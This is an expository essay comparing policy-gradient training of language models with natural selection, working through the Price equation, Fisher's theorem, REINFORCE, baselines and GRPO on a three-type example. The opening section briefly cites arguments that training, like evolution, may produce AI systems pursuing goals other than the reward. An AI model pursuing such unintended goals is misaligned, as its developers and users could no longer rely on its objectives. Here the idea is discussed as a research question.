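# Policy gradients, replicator dynamics and the Price equation: how far learning and natural selection share the same mathematics

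## Populations, policies and the comparison of training with evolution

In natural selection, inherited traits become more or less common in a population because their bearers leave different numbers of descendants. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Several equations from the two subjects look alike. In both, each alternative has a score and a share, the shares add up to one, and alternatives with high scores tend to gain share while the rest lose it.

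People now draw conclusions about AI training from evolution, so it matters how the two are alike, and researchers differ on this. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, presents natural selection, Bayesian updating and most training algorithms as special cases of one law. He derives it from the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into parts, and he states that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical claim. Daniel Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts the unification but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts the parts of an algorithm under headings without showing which evolutionary mechanism could carry the algorithm out. The equations can also differ slightly. For a very simple learner, *Demonstrating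 Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a learning equation that "closely resembles, but does not quite recover" the standard equation of evolutionary game theory.

The comparison matters in practice because it is used to make a prediction about AI. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproduction but produced people who often pursue other things, such as sweet food that harms them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares infer that training may miss its target in a similar way. Some writers use the mathematics as support. For example, the essay *Genes did misalignment first* cites conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

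### Frequencies and probabilities

Suppose a population of 1,000 bacteria has 600 of type X, 300 of type Y and 100 of type Z. For many purposes, a biologist can describe it by its frequencies alone, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The same list describes a single learner that chooses action X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%. The learner's list of probabilities is called its *policy*, written π. A *type* is anything whose share of a population or of total probability can grow or shrink, such as a genotype, an action, a whole response from a language model or a hypothesis.

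Both lists are points on the same *simplex*, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With three types, the simplex is a triangle. Each corner represents a population with only one type, or a learner that always takes the same action. The point (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is closest to the X corner. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) matches actions, policies and rewards in reinforcement learning to types, distributions over types and fitness in evolutionary game theory.

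A population can stand in for a policy that randomises. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that if each individual always plays the same action, but different individuals may play different ones, drawing individuals at random gives the same actions, in the same proportions, as sampling from such a policy. The equivalence holds for single draws but not for repeated observations of one individual, because that individual never changes its action, whereas a single learner plays a mixture.

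Natural selection also requires more than a list of shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. A policy meets the first condition because it spreads its probability over several actions, and rewards roughly meet the second. The third holds automatically, because action Y tomorrow is the same action as Y today. But actions aren't born and don't die, and a learner's probabilities change only because a learning rule changes them.

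### Three types, worked through

The rest of the vocabulary needs only three types. Keep X, Y and Z at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let them earn *rewards* of 1, 3 and 1.5. The *expected reward*, V, is the average reward under the current policy:

V = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.65

A type's *advantage* is its reward minus V, so the advantage is 3 − 1.65 = 1.35 for Y, −0.65 for X and −0.15 for Z. Z has a higher reward than X, the most common type, but is still below average because Y raises the average. The advantages, weighted by each type's probability, always sum to zero, and here −0.39 + 0.405 − 0.015 = 0.

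*Fitness* is the factor by which a type's numbers multiply in one round. If the rewards above are fitnesses, the 600, 300 and 100 bacteria become 600, 900 and 150, so the population grows by a factor of 1.65. *Relative fitness* is a type's fitness divided by that factor, so Y's relative fitness is 3 / 1.65 ≈ 1.82. A type's new frequency is its old frequency multiplied by its relative fitness.

| Type | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Relative fitness | Frequency after one round |
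|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.606 | 0.364 |
| Y | 0.3 | 3 | 1.35 | 1.818 | 0.545 |
| Z | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.15 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

Treating a reward as a fitness is an assumption. In Frank's derivation, relative fitness describes how the frequencies changed, whatever the cause. A reward is only an input to a learning rule, and different rules turn the same reward into different changes. Unlike fitness, a reward can be negative. Adding 10 to all three rewards also leaves every advantage unchanged but lowers Y's relative fitness from 1.82 to 13 / 11.65 ≈ 1.12.

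A learner cannot push its probabilities around freely, since they have to stay non-negative and sum to one. The usual remedy is to adjust unconstrained scores, one per action, called *logits*, and to convert them with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentiating the logits 1.792, 1.099 and 0 gives 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the policy unchanged.

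The *gradient* of V is the list of its slopes, one for each number the learner can adjust. Raising Y's logit by 0.01 raises V from 1.65 to about 1.65405, a slope of roughly 0.405. The slopes for X and Z are −0.39 and −0.015. Gradient ascent changes each logit by a small amount proportional to its slope, so here it raises Y's logit, lowers X's by nearly as much and barely changes Z's.

*Covariance* measures how much two quantities vary together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If each type has a trait equal to 1 for Y and 0 for the others, the covariance of reward with this trait is 0.3 × 3 − 1.65 × 0.3 = 0.405, which is also the slope for Y's logit. With relative fitness in place of reward, the covariance is 0.245, which is Y's gain in the table, from 0.3 to 0.545.

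Last comes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. For the frequencies after one round, compared with those before it:

0.364 ln(0.364 / 0.6) + 0.545 ln(0.545 / 0.3) + 0.091 ln(0.091 / 0.1) ≈ 0.135

Swapping the two lists gives 0.131, so the divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on direction. For small changes, the two directions give nearly the same value.

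### Reinforcement training of language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, that determine the probability of every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a response with probability 0.36. So the model is a policy, and each complete response can count as a type.

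Training then runs in rounds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) outlines the procedure, which generates responses to a prompt, assigns each a reward, and updates the model to favour those with higher rewards. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or from a reward model, a second network that developers have trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The same procedure can run with random numbers as rewards, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* studies that case.

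Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). Suppose a group of ten contains six X, three Y and one Z. The average reward is 1.65 and the standard deviation about 0.90, so each X response gets a weight of −0.73, each Y response 1.51 and the Z response −0.17. The update then changes the parameters to make the tokens in Y responses more probable and those in X and Z responses less probable.

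The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that in the plainest version of the update, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward. The book also names two problems with this version. Each batch of responses can be used for only one update, and a large step based on a noisy estimate can wreck the model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO borrows heavily, addresses both. It lets developers reuse responses by correcting for the fact that a slightly earlier version of the model wrote them. It also removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, say 20%, away from its value under that earlier version. Developers commonly add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model and a frozen reference copy, to limit how far training for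 reward moves the model from that copy.

One difference from the three-type example is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. No model can store a separate logit for each of them, and changing the weights to favour one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

### Where the population sits

The training just described involves one model. The population, if there is one, consists of that model's possible responses, and the frequency of a response is its probability. A response that earns a high reward becomes more common because the training procedure changes the weights that generate it, not because the response reproduces.

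Other methods work with an actual population of models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models by making 30 copies of the model in each round and adding a little random noise to all the parameters of each copy. They scored every copy on the task and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then they averaged the 30 noise vectors, weighting each by its copy's rescaled score, and added a multiple of the result to the original parameters. They made the next 30 copies from these updated parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) classes such evolution strategies as zeroth-order methods, meaning they need only the scores and never compute a gradient by working backwards through the network.

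Qiu and colleagues had each copy always pick its most probable token, so a given copy answered a given prompt in only one way. All the variation in answers to a prompt therefore came from differences between parameter vectors. In standard reinforcement training, the population is instead the many behaviours sampled from one parameter vector.

The two can also occur together. In the simulations of Bouteiller and colleagues, 200,000 learners meet in random pairs, play simple games and adjust their own softmax policies after each encounter. The society is a population of parameter vectors, and each learner is mathematically a population of actions. Frank connects a population of vectors to a single vector by taking the limit as the vectors converge on their mean. In that limit, the statistical slope of fitness across the population becomes the ordinary gradient at that point.

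A result about one kind of population does not automatically carry over to the other. Different parameter vectors can give the same policy, as logits of 1.792, 1.099 and 0 and logits of 11.792, 11.099 and 10 do. In a large network, many settings of the weights may agree on every training prompt and differ on other prompts. Arguments about what an AI system ends up pursuing are mostly about these settings, but an equation for how fast response Y gains probability does not determine which of them training will reach.

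Some of these arguments use a looser notion of selection that fits neither case exactly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selecting computations inside a network. A computation's influence is the degree to which the system's actions depend on it, and this influence grows when the behaviour the computation causes earns reward. This usage is reasonable, but several computations may contribute to one action, and their influences need not add up to one. They are not frequencies, so the equations for points on a simplex do not apply to them without further work.

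It is also uncertain where a genome belongs in this scheme. In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) objected that evolution shaped the architecture and learning rules of brains, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which engineers choose along with the architecture. On that view, the natural counterpart of gradient descent is the learning an animal does within its lifetime. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this is basically correct, but that evolution still illustrates the more general point that a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal.

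## The Price equation: splitting change into selection and transmission

The average value of a trait can change because types with high values gain share from types with low values, or because a type's descendants differ from their ancestors. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in an average into these two parts. Price had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory in London (Gardner, *Price's equation made clear*, 2020). Frank's law of learning starts from this equation, so the claim that training and natural selection follow one law depends partly on what the equation can explain.

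### Deriving the equation

Take a population of ancestors and a population of descendants, and number the types i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives each symbol a strict meaning:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| qᵢ | share of the ancestors that belong to type i |
| qᵢ′ | share of the descendants whose ancestors belonged to type i |
| wᵢ | fitness of type i |
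| zᵢ | trait value of type i among the ancestors |
| zᵢ′ | average trait value among the descendants of type i |

A bar marks a population average and Δ marks a change, so Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ. The trait can be anything measurable, such as body weight or the number of copies of a gene.

The definition of qᵢ′ is unusual because it groups descendants by ancestry, whatever their own traits. If 300 of Y's 900 descendants mutate into type Z, they still count towards Y's share, and the mutation appears as a change in the average trait of Y's descendants.

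The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ and adding it back changes nothing, but it allows a regrouping:

Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the *selection term*, which holds each type's trait fixed and lets the shares change. The second sum is the *transmission term*. It adds up the trait differences between descendants and ancestors, weighted by the new shares.

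From the definition of fitness, qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄. With this substitution, the selection term becomes

Σ qᵢ (wᵢ / w̄ − 1) zᵢ = (average of wz − w̄ z̄) / w̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The same substitution turns the transmission term into E(w Δz) / w̄, where E stands for the average over the ancestors. Together they give the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The derivation doesn't require a small step, a large population or a straight-line relation between trait and fitness, because each line only rearranges the one before. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, obtains the same result from the product rule for finite differences. When both factors of a product bx change, the product changes by bΔx + x′Δb, where x′ is the new value of x. Ordinary calculus drops the term ΔbΔx because it is negligible for tiny steps, but the finite version includes it by using x′ instead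 of x. In the Price equation, the new shares qᵢ′ take the place of x′.

The equation also stays exact because wᵢ measures what actually happened. If lightning kills half of the Y bacteria before they divide, Y's fitness halves, however well adapted Y was. Gardner notes that biologists who want to leave out luck can use expected fitness, averaged over the possible outcomes.

He adds that a covariance describes selection only if one of the two quantities is a growth factor that links an old share to a new one. A reward meets this condition only if the learning rule multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to that action's reward.

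### The equation on three types

In this example, the trait is the length of a stretch of DNA, which is 10, 20 and 40 for X, Y and Z, and the rewards of 1, 3 and 1.5 are treated as fitnesses. The average length starts at 16. After one round the frequencies are again 0.364, 0.545 and 0.091. If all descendants copy their ancestors faithfully, the average rises by 2.18 to 18.18.

The covariance gives the same figure. The average of fitness times length is 30, and the product of the two averages is 1.65 × 16 = 26.4, so the covariance is 3.6. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.65 gives 2.18. Z has the longest stretch but loses a little share, so the average length rises only because Y displaces X.

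If every descendant's stretch is 1 shorter than its ancestor's, the selection term is still 2.18 but the transmission term is −1, so the average rises by only 1.18, to 17.18. If the stretch shortens by 1 only in Y's descendants, the transmission term is −0.545, because they make up 54.5% of the new population, even though Y made up 30% of the ancestors.

A second round with the same fitnesses and faithful copying raises the average by 1.39, compared with 2.18 in the first round. Calculating the 1.39 requires the full list of frequencies, fitnesses and trait values, because the first round's covariance and average fitness aren't enough. Some critics consider this a defect and call it dynamic insufficiency. Frank replies that biologists can run standard genetic models forward only because those models assume more at the start, and that the Price equation does equally well given the same assumptions.

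### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so the selection term becomes Var(w) / w̄. In the example, the variance of fitness is 3.525 − 1.65² = 0.8025, so the selection term is 0.8025 / 1.65 = 0.486. This matches the rise in average fitness from 1.65 to 2.136. If a learner's rewards act as fitnesses, its expected reward V rises by the same amount.

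This is a simple form of the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta, 2022) states that the selective change in relative fitness equals its variance, with no division by w̄. In the example, mean fitness relative to the old average rises from 1 to 1.295, and this increase of 0.295 equals the variance of relative fitness.

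In his own version, Fisher regressed individuals' fitness on the genes they carry, which gives each gene an average effect. If selection changes the gene frequencies while the average effects stay fixed, mean fitness changes by the *additive genetic variance*, the part of the variance in fitness explained by adding up the genes' separate effects. The entire variance counts in the example because bacteria that copy themselves whole pass on every combination of genes intact, whereas sexual reproduction breaks combinations up.

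A variance is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower average fitness, but changes in the types' own fitness can. Suppose the population grows crowded and every type's fitness falls by 0.6. The selection term is still +0.486, but the transmission term is −0.6, so average fitness drops from 1.65 to about 1.54.

Price (1972) traced decades of confusion to readers who thought Fisher was describing the total change in fitness, when he meant only the part due to natural selection. Frank reports that Fisher himself complained of this misreading in 1941, insisting that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness.

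### Robertson, Price and a slow reception

The animal geneticist Alan Robertson arrived at the covariance term before Price, in 1966, while modelling how farmers cull dairy cattle. Price (1970) presented his own version in *Selection and Covariance* as a "preliminary communication" about a new mathematical treatment of selection in general. According to LaGatta, that paper already contained the equation with both terms, and in 1972 Price extended it to populations with several levels, such as individuals within groups.

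In August 1973 Price wrote to the biologist William Hamilton that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* adds that Hamilton, who used the method in his papers and lectures, later wondered whether only he and Price had the kind of mind to find it useful.

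Price's complaint is easy to see in the numbers. A covariance equals a slope multiplied by a variance:

Cov(w, z) = β Var(z)

Here β is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. It comes closest to what Price called selection pressure, and the Lande equation uses the same slope for many traits at once. In the example, the population's trait variance, Var(z), is 84 and β is about 0.043, so their product is 3.6. A steeper slope in a more uniform population could give the same product.

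### Is the equation a tautology?

In a 2011 book, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and warned that biologists may mistake it for a model. Frank believes he was the first to describe it as a mathematical tautology, in 1995. He meant only that it expresses the same quantity in another form, as the analysis of variance does when it splits a total variance into parts. He considers such a rewriting valuable if it makes further derivations easier or reveals relations hidden in the old form.

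The best example comes from the study of altruism. Biologists argued for decades about whether altruism spreads because it helps relatives who share the altruist's genes, or because groups with many altruists do better than others. Gardner credits the Price equation with largely resolving the argument. One can split the covariance between altruism and fitness into the effect of an individual's own trait and the effect of its partners' traits, or into a part between groups and a part within groups. Both splits add up to the same total, so Gardner regards kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process. The identity was useful because each side had thought it was describing something different.

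The economist Matthijs van Veelen has been the Price equation's most persistent critic. He and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that a team must always score one more goal than its opponent. Gardner answers that a child learning football needs to be told this, and that the Price equation likewise defines selection and does not predict its results.

van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, offers a better argument than the joke. He accepts the algebra but objects when biologists read β as the effect of the trait on fitness. The three types show why. Fitness climbs from 1 to 3 as length goes from 10 to 20, then falls to 1.5 at length 40. A straight line fits this badly, whereas the curve w = −2.83 + 0.475z − 0.00917z² passes through all three points. Each leads to a correct expression for the covariance:

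- straight line: 0.0429 × 84 = 3.6
- curve: 0.475 × 84 − 0.00917 × 3,960 = 39.9 − 36.3 = 3.6

The number 3,960 is the covariance of z with z². The two expressions give the same total, but the coefficient on z is eleven times larger in the second. Van Veelen's *generalised Price equation* produces an identity like these for every statistical model that contains a constant and a linear term. Since all of these identities are always true, the original equation's being true is no reason to prefer its coefficient to the others.

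The choice matters once the population changes. With X removed, Y and Z remain in a ratio of three to one, and their average length then falls from 25 to about 22.9. The curve predicts this correctly, but a reader who took the slope of 0.043 for the effect of length would expect a rise. In van Veelen's own example, fitness is twice the square of a genetic score that can be 0, ½ or 1. The slope β is 1 if the parents score 0 or ½, and 3 if they score ½ or 1, although the same rule links genes to fitness in both cases.

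Van Veelen proposes choosing the model by ordinary statistical tests before interpreting its coefficients. Often there will be too little data to do this. If a population consists of two individuals, one with a gene and two offspring and the other with neither, β is exactly 2, but we can't conclude much about the gene. The same caution applies to the curve above, because three points with different trait values always lie on some curve of that kind.

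Gardner replies to part of this, correctly, that the equation does not assume a straight line, because the slope times the variance gives the correct selection term however poorly the line fits. In the example, 0.0429 × 84 is 3.6 even though the line misses the points. But his reply covers only the round that has already happened. Van Veelen's objection is to applying the slope to another population, and he is right about that.

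Biologists still disagree about one practical case of this, Hamilton's rule, which holds that altruism spreads when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the altruist. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* documents published views ranging from the claim that the rule almost never holds to the claim that it is as general as natural selection itself. The claim of full generality comes from derivations that use the Price equation. Van Veelen attributes the long disagreement to the use of the original equation where a generalised one was needed.

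### Covariance without causation

Even a well-chosen curve may not describe a causal effect. Suppose the stretch of DNA has no function, and Y multiplies fastest because it also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. The covariance between length and fitness is still 3.6. If a biologist swaps the stretches of X and Y, so that X has length 20 and Y has length 10, all three types multiply exactly as before, but the covariance becomes −4.35. Length never affected fitness; Y's original stretch just happened to be in the same cells as the resistance gene.

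In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, the philosophers Okasha and Otsuka apply Elliott Sober's distinction to such cases. There is selection *for* a trait when differences in the trait cause differences in fitness, and selection *of* a trait when the two are only associated. In the example, there is selection for resistance and selection of short or long DNA. The covariance between a trait and fitness isn't enough to tell which kind of selection is happening. It can also be zero when the trait does affect fitness, if selection on another trait cancels the effect.

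As another example, suppose fast deer leave two offspring and slow deer one, whatever herd they live in. A herd with nine fast deer and one slow one averages 1.9 offspring, and a herd with the opposite mix averages 1.1. The between-group part of the covariance is therefore positive, even though living in a fast herd doesn't increase the number of offspring a deer leaves. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that this part does not measure group selection in the usual sense. This limits Gardner's result about altruism, because two equally exact splits of one covariance may not describe the causes equally well.

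They raise a separate difficulty about the two terms, which applies even if association is enough for selection. When only Y's descendants lose 1 unit of length, the average rises by 1.64. Without the loss it would have risen by 2.18, so transmission made a difference of −0.55. With equal fitnesses and the same loss, it would have fallen by 0.30, so selection made a difference of 1.94. These two differences add up to 1.39, not 1.64, because Y has both the shortened descendants and the highest fitness, so both calculations include the interaction between the two processes. The differences add up to the total only if the changes in transmission do not covary with fitness, as when every descendant loses 1 unit.

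Okasha and Otsuka propose first stating a causal model, as a diagram of which quantities affect which, and then treating the terms of the Price equation as estimates of the model's parts. In the simplest diagram, an ancestor's genes affect both its fitness and its descendants' genes, and nothing else connects the two. In their contrasting example, a gene increases fertility but also drives its carriers into a region with high radiation. The gene's effect on behaviour then changes both survival and the mutation rate, so the terms no longer correspond to separate mechanisms. Both models are compatible with the Price equation, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

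Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that the argument for this proposal gives reason to expect hidden common causes, which would make the effects impossible to estimate, yet these are set aside for simplicity. He would rather identify causes using partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side, which give the response to a small change in one quantity while the others stay fixed. There is still little disagreement on the main question. Frank, the equation's strongest advocate, now writes that the split is purely algebraic and that causes enter only when someone decides which quantities to hold fixed in a comparison.

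Engineers who train a language model with reinforcement learning know how rewards change the probabilities of responses, because they wrote the update rule. But they may not know which features of a response caused its reward. If longer responses score higher, the grader may favour length, or careful reasoning may take more words and also reach the right answer more often. The covariance between reward and length can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the engineers would have to intervene, for instance by padding responses with empty sentences and grading them again.

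## Why the REINFORCE update is a covariance, and how it matches Price's

In the three-type example, the slope of expected reward for Y's logit is 0.405, and so is the covariance between reward and being of type Y. The same agreement holds for every parameter of every policy with smoothly varying probabilities. It underlies REINFORCE, the basic method for training a policy from sampled rewards, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for networks of randomly firing units. After each trial, every parameter θ changes by

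Δθ = α (R − b) s

Here α is the learning rate, R is the reward and b is a *baseline*, a number to compare the reward with. The *score* s is the slope of log π with respect to θ, for the action the learner took. A positive score means raising θ makes that action more probable.

### From expected reward to a covariance

Expected reward is V = Σ πᵢRᵢ. The rewards don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute to its slope:

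∂V/∂θ = Σ Rᵢ ∂πᵢ/∂θ

A learner that tries one action at a time cannot evaluate this sum directly, because it covers all actions. The slope of a logarithm offers a way round. Since ∂ log πᵢ/∂θ equals ∂πᵢ/∂θ divided by πᵢ, each ∂πᵢ/∂θ equals πᵢsᵢ, and the sum becomes an average over the learner's own behaviour:

∂V/∂θ = Σ πᵢRᵢsᵢ = E[R s]

The learner can estimate this average by acting, multiplying each reward by the score of the action taken, and averaging the products. This works even if nobody has a formula for the reward function, as the lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 point out.

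The score itself averages to zero. Its average is Σ πᵢsᵢ = Σ ∂πᵢ/∂θ, which is the slope of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. Changing a parameter can only move probability from some actions to others. The covariance of reward and score is therefore

Cov(R, s) = E[R s] − E[R] E[s] = E[R s] − V × 0 = ∂V/∂θ

With softmax, the score for Y's logit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when the learner takes Y and −0.3 when it takes X or Z. The slope is then

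0.6 × 1 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.5 × (−0.3) = 0.405

The same calculation gives −0.39 for X's logit and −0.015 for Z's. In general, the slope for an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average update moves the logits from 1.792, 1.099 and 0 to about 1.753, 1.139 and −0.0015.

Williams also proved a version for tasks with many steps and a single reward at the end, which adds up the scores of all the steps. This suits language models, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every token gets the same reward, whether or not it helped. Williams found this version especially slow, which he attributed to spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps. In language model training, the reward in the covariance may already include the KL penalty, as in a setup that *Reinforcement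 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

### What a baseline changes

In practice, updates come from samples, and a single sample can be misleading. The table shows how the logits of X, Y and Z change after one action, with a learning rate of 1.

| Action taken | Probability | Change with no baseline | Change with baseline 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.26, 0.195, 0.065 |
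| Y | 0.3 | −1.8, 2.1, −0.3 | −0.81, 0.945, −0.135 |
| Z | 0.1 | −0.9, −0.45, 1.35 | 0.09, 0.045, −0.135 |
| Average | | −0.39, 0.405, −0.015 | −0.39, 0.405, −0.015 |

Without a baseline, taking X raises X's logit even though X has the lowest reward, because that reward is still positive. The average change in X's logit is negative only because draws of Y, though rarer, lower it by a larger amount. With the average reward as the baseline, taking X itself lowers X's logit.

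The averages agree because a baseline contributes E[b s] = b E[s] = 0. The variance, summed over the three logits, falls from 2.45 to 0.22. Subtracting 10 from every reward also leaves the average update unchanged, but raises the variance to about 34. A baseline of 2.07 gives the lowest variance, 0.13. It is above the average reward because its calculation gives more weight to actions with large scores. Williams reports that Dayan tested such variance-minimising baselines in 1990 and found only a slight gain in speed over using the average reward.

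The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken. GRPO slightly violates this condition, because the group average it subtracts includes the response's own reward. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average update to nine tenths of the gradient for a group of ten. Multiplying each reward's difference from the group average by the response's score, then averaging over the group, is also the textbook way to calculate a sample covariance. For the group of six X, three Y and one Z, the result is exactly −0.39, 0.405 and −0.015.

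Variance can affect which policy the learner ends up with, as well as how long learning takes. Williams describes a learner with two actions, both with positive rewards, and no baseline. Taking either action raises its probability, so a learner that happens to take the worse action many times in a row can settle on it permanently. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better action.

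Noise also has a smaller effect on the average change in the probabilities. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) models REINFORCE with two actions as a random process in which the baseline helps set the size of the noise. Softmax is a curved function, so noise in the logits does not cancel out in the probabilities, but pulls them towards one half. A baseline therefore does not affect the average change in the logits, but it can slightly alter the average change in the probabilities.

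### The two covariances side by side

Price's selection term is Cov(w, z) / w̄, and the average REINFORCE update is α Cov(R, s). Price's covariance gives the change in a population's average trait, whereas REINFORCE's gives the average change in a parameter, such as Y's logit, which is not itself an average over the three actions.

The scaling also differs, because Price's equation divides the covariance by average fitness, which depends on the population, whereas REINFORCE multiplies it by α, which an engineer chooses. If all three rewards are ten times larger, selection does not change but the REINFORCE update is ten times larger. Adding 10 to every reward slows selection but leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged.

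Price's equation is also exact for steps of any size, whereas the gradient is the slope at one point and predicts the effect of a step well only if the step is small. With a learning rate of 1, the gradient predicts that V will rise by 0.316, and the actual rise is 0.344. With a learning rate of 10, it predicts a rise of 3.16, which is impossible because V cannot exceed 3; the actual rise is 1.34. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that following a local direction does not guarantee reaching the best policy overall.

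### An exact bridge

Despite these differences, there is an exact link if the trait in Price's equation is the score at the current parameters. Before selection, the average score is zero. If each action's share then grows in proportion to its reward, the average score becomes E[R s] / V, which is the gradient divided by V. This holds even for a language model, with whole responses as types. But the score is an awkward trait, because a given response's score changes whenever the parameters do.

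*Exponential families* remove this difficulty. In such a policy, each action i has a fixed list of features T(i), and its probability is proportional to exp(θ · T(i)), with one parameter for each feature. Taking the logarithm gives θ · T(i) minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. The slope of that last part is the average of T, so the score is

s(i) = T(i) − E[T]

*Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to control queues and share work between servers. In these systems, the long-run probabilities of the states form an exponential family, so the method can estimate gradients without first learning the value of each state. In the paper's experiments, it found near-optimal policies faster than a standard method that learns those values.

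Subtracting a constant from T doesn't affect a covariance, so the two processes compare as follows:

- gradient of expected reward: ∂V/∂θ = Cov(R, T)
- one round of selection: change in the average of T = Cov(R, T) / V

In a softmax over separate logits, T has one entry per action, equal to 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The average of T is then the list of action probabilities. Dividing −0.39, 0.405 and −0.015 by 1.65 gives −0.236, 0.245 and −0.009. Selection adds these numbers to the probabilities, while REINFORCE with a learning rate of 1/1.65 adds them to the logits. Bouteiller and colleagues note this match for simple games.

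The results are very different. Selection changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.364, 0.545 and 0.091. The REINFORCE step changes them to about 0.495, 0.401 and 0.104, because softmax then converts the new logits into probabilities.

The features need not single out individual actions. Suppose the three types again have DNA lengths of 10, 20 and 40, and a learner can adjust only one number, θ. Each type's starting probability is multiplied by exp(θ × length), and the results are then normalised. At θ = 0, the slope of expected reward is Cov(R, length) = 3.6, the same covariance as in the bacterial example. Selection raised the average length from 16 to 18.18. The learner reaches the same average at a θ of about 0.022, but with probabilities of 0.514, 0.320 and 0.166. Its expected reward is then 1.72, compared with 2.14 after selection. Raising θ here increases the probability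 of Z, the longest type, more than that of Y, whereas selection increased only Y's share.

Williams proved a related result for exponential families that use the average of a single feature, T, as their parameter. The score is then (T − E[T]) / Var(T), so the gradient of expected reward is Cov(R, T) / Var(T). This is the slope β that came closest to Price's selection pressure, with reward R in place of fitness.

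Williams's definition also allows the learning rate to depend on the current parameters. For a learner with two actions that adjusts the probability p of one of them directly, he considered a rate of αp(1 − p), which cancels the variance in the score. With no baseline, the update becomes

Δp = α R (y − p)

where y is 1 if the learner takes that action and 0 otherwise. The average change is α Cov(R, y), which is Price's selection term with α in place of 1/V. So at least one member of the REINFORCE family does change the probabilities as selection would, on average. Setting α to 1/V would often be impractical, though, since a single well-rewarded action could push p above 1.

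### How much of the claim survives

The claim that "REINFORCE is the Price equation" therefore holds for the covariance but not for the change that follows from it. In Frank's law, the main part of a change is a force multiplied by a metric, a matrix that sets how far each parameter moves in response. Selection's metric is the covariance matrix of the traits, while plain gradient ascent's is constant. The metric partly determines whether one step takes Y to 0.545 or to 0.401.

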